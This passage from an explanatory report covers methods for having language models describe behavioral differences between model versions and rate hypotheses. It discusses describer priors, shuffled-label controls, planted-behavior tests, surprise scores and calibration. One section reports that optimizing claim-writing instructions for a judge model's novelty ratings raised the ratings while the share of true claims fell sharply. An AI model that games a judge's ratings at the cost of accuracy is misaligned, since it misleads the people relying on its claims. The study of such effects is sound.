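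Bao and colleagues call the first two figures in each row the prior and the posterior. The prior is how often the model proposes an idea, and the posterior is how many pairs a judge thinks the idea explains. The change from 6% to 77% for neighboring fields is therefore not a change in a single belief. Also, only 77% of the judge's answers stayed the same when the two papers swapped places.

Their larger claim is that reviewers follow an unwritten code, rewarding a good story and broad connections while writing about rigor. Across the 20 hypotheses, how often the comments mentioned a point correlated at 0.49 with the prior and −0.14 with the posterior. With only 20 hypotheses, −0.14 is indistinguishable from zero. An unwritten code could explain the results, but so could a language model finding connections with other fields easier to recognize in a summary than theoretical rigor. Changing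 a paper's framing while keeping its results the same would help to decide between these explanations.

### Why a guessable category can still be a finding

A category on the data-free list can still be part of a real finding, because the list doesn't show which model does something more often, or by how much.

Suppose a describer lists 50 plausible changes before reading anything, and four of them turn out to be true of the new version. There are 230,300 ways to choose four items from 50, so the data provided a lot of information even though every category was already on the list. A developer learns something from finding out that tables have become much more common, even if "offers a table" was an obvious candidate.

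In the study of papers, o3-mini's list did not predict which explanations held. The overlap would make the findings less valuable if it had. Across the 20 hypotheses, the correlation between how often o3-mini listed an explanation and how many pairs it explained is −0.39, calculated from the published figures. Theoretical rigor was the most common guess but one of the weaker explanations.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes ExperiGen, a system that proposes hypotheses and tests them on data. The paper measures the data's contribution by how much the hypotheses improve predictions. It reports that a model using the hypotheses predicted outcomes 10% to 12% better than the same kind of model with no examples or only three. This is evidence that the hypotheses contain information the model wasn't already using, but the model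 might still have been able to list them without the data.

### Shuffled labels, planted behaviors and other describers

A data-free list is an imperfect baseline because the describer produces it without information about the kind of text it will read. Replies about cooking and travel, for example, would lead it to propose categories even if the two versions were identical. To measure this effect, a developer can shuffle the version labels, as in the control for false alarms, and look at the categories the describer proposes before any test removes some of them. Any category that appears as often with shuffled labels as with the real ones reflects the texts and the describer, not a difference between the versions.

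A developer can plant known behaviors to measure directly which ones the method misses because of the describing model's prior. The developer first has the describing model write several lists of likely behaviors without seeing any data, then picks ten behaviors that appear on most of the lists and ten that appear on none, such as comparing prices to the cost of a stamp. The developer plants each behavior in a separate copy of the model being studied, at the same rate, and uses a simple program to confirm that it occurs. If the method finds nine of the listed behaviors and three of the unlisted ones, the describing model's prior is the likely reason for the difference.

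Most of the behaviors planted in earlier tests were not chosen to be hard for the describing model to guess in advance. Pope and colleagues picked personas that show readily in text, and a describer could easily think of a narcissist or a music lover. The Gemma model's assumption that the user is a woman went undetected, but the prompts rarely gave it a chance to appear, so the failure is weak evidence about the describer. The unusual combinations that Jiang and colleagues planted, such as Croatian with emojis, come closer to being hard to guess. A language model often missed them while the SAE method recovered them, but the limit on how many correlations the model could list may have mattered as much as its expectations.

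Replacing the describing model with another is easier. Bao and colleagues repeated their study with models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Google. Connections with neighboring fields were among the five largest gains from prior to posterior with every model, and rigor was among the two largest losses. On average, the other models agreed with 89% of the OpenAI model's judgments about certain heuristics, such as whether a paper tells a good interdisciplinary story.

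Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that the result is robust, and it does reduce the chance that the result is an accident of one model's training. But they also point out that the major model families learn from similar collections of web pages, code and books, so four models could share a prior and repeat the same mistake. A category that only one describer reports is worth checking, since it may be a mistake or something the other models missed because of their priors.

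### Whether a language model can rate surprise

Even a modest comparison can produce more true differences than a person wants to read, so it is tempting to have a language model pick the surprising ones. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, define surprise as a change in a model's belief. They ask the model several times whether a hypothesis is true, then ask again after showing it the result of a test. If it says yes k times out of n before the result and m times out of n after it, the estimated beliefs are

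before = (1 + k) / (2 + n)

after = (1 + k + m) / (2 + 2n)

Suppose the model answers yes three times out of ten before it is given the result and nine times out of ten afterward. The belief then rises from 0.33 to 0.59, and the finding counts as surprising because the belief has crossed 0.5. In an evaluation with more than 500 hypotheses, 67% of the findings that met this criterion also surprised experts in the field.

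That is encouraging for using a model as a filter, because a rater that shares the describer's prior can recognize guesses the describer would have made anyway and mark them as unsurprising. But it can only rate findings that someone has proposed. The 67% covers findings that surprised the model, so it doesn't show how many would surprise an expert but not the model.

Surprise also fades as findings accumulate. A developer who knows that a new version uses more tables will hardly be surprised that it uses more tables in travel advice. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed experts some of the system's "surprising" findings alongside the most similar earlier ones. The experts judged that earlier results already suggested 13 of 44 findings in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. When the rating model also received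 related earlier findings, it rated about 37% fewer findings as surprising.

A model can also be too confident in its predictions, which makes ordinary results look surprising. In *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025) had GPT-4o predict the correlations between 2,096 pairs of real-world variables, such as temperature and ice cream sales. When they asked it for a mean and standard deviation, its 95% ranges contained the true value in only 49.1% of cases. It gave the same standard deviation, 0.1, for 74% of the pairs. Their method instead derived the ranges from the probabilities GPT-4o gave to different answers, and used 300 other correlations to decide how wide to make them. These ranges contained the true value in 89.2% of cases, and the method predicted the direction of the correlation correctly in 78.8%.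 A developer could similarly have a describer predict how often each behavior will occur, and use known differences between older models to correct its confidence.

Yang and Shi found that the choice of rater can decide whether a result counts as surprising. They had Claude Sonnet draft 30 claims and keep ten that it believed but expected other models to doubt. On one of the two tables, this raised R by 1.77 claims per run over asking for ten claims directly, and the share of true claims rose from 79% to 83%. The gain remained when measured against other models' expectations. When measured against Sonnet's own prior, it was no longer statistically significant after accounting for claims that recurred across runs.

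Sonnet doesn't seem to have followed the instructions literally, either. In separate ratings, it gave only 27% of the claims it had kept a probability of at least 55%, compared with 45% of the claims it had dropped. The selection helped, but Sonnet's stated beliefs are a poor explanation of why.

Rewarding a system for high ratings from a judge is riskier. When Yang and Shi optimized the instructions for Claude Opus's ratings of novelty and quality, the ratings rose for all three models that wrote claims, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%. This is a reason to test hypotheses first and use ratings of how interesting they are, like those of Kempf and colleagues, only to sort the ones that pass.

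### What human reviewers add

People can notice things that language models miss. Specialists in suicide prevention identified spite as one of the reasons for staying alive, but TopicGPT did not. But people also have priors, which may resemble the model's because it learned from human writing. In the study of papers, reviewers' comments tended to mention the points that o3-mini listed without being given any data. A person who reads the replies with the usual categories in mind could miss the same things as the describing model.

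Seeing the model's categories first makes this more likely. When answering questions about the bills, 13% of TopicGPT users, 7% of BASS users and 5% of LLooM users repeated their tool's topic descriptions word for word. BASS users may therefore have accepted 93% of its suggestions partly for convenience.

Even so, having people choose the labels seems to have helped with unfamiliar material. Raters preferred BASS users' answers for both collections, and on the science fiction stories BASS's groups scored 0.69 for matching the known themes, against 0.18 for TopicGPT. BASS scored lower than TopicGPT on another measure, the degree to which each group consists of a single theme (0.28 against 0.35). Li and colleagues built BASS themselves, and each tool had only 15 users per collection.

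A developer can keep reviewers' expectations separate from the describer's by having the reviewers write down what they expect before they see any results. The reviewers can then read some replies from each cluster and describe them before looking at the label. Their initial lists show which findings were new to them, just as the data-free lists do for the describer.
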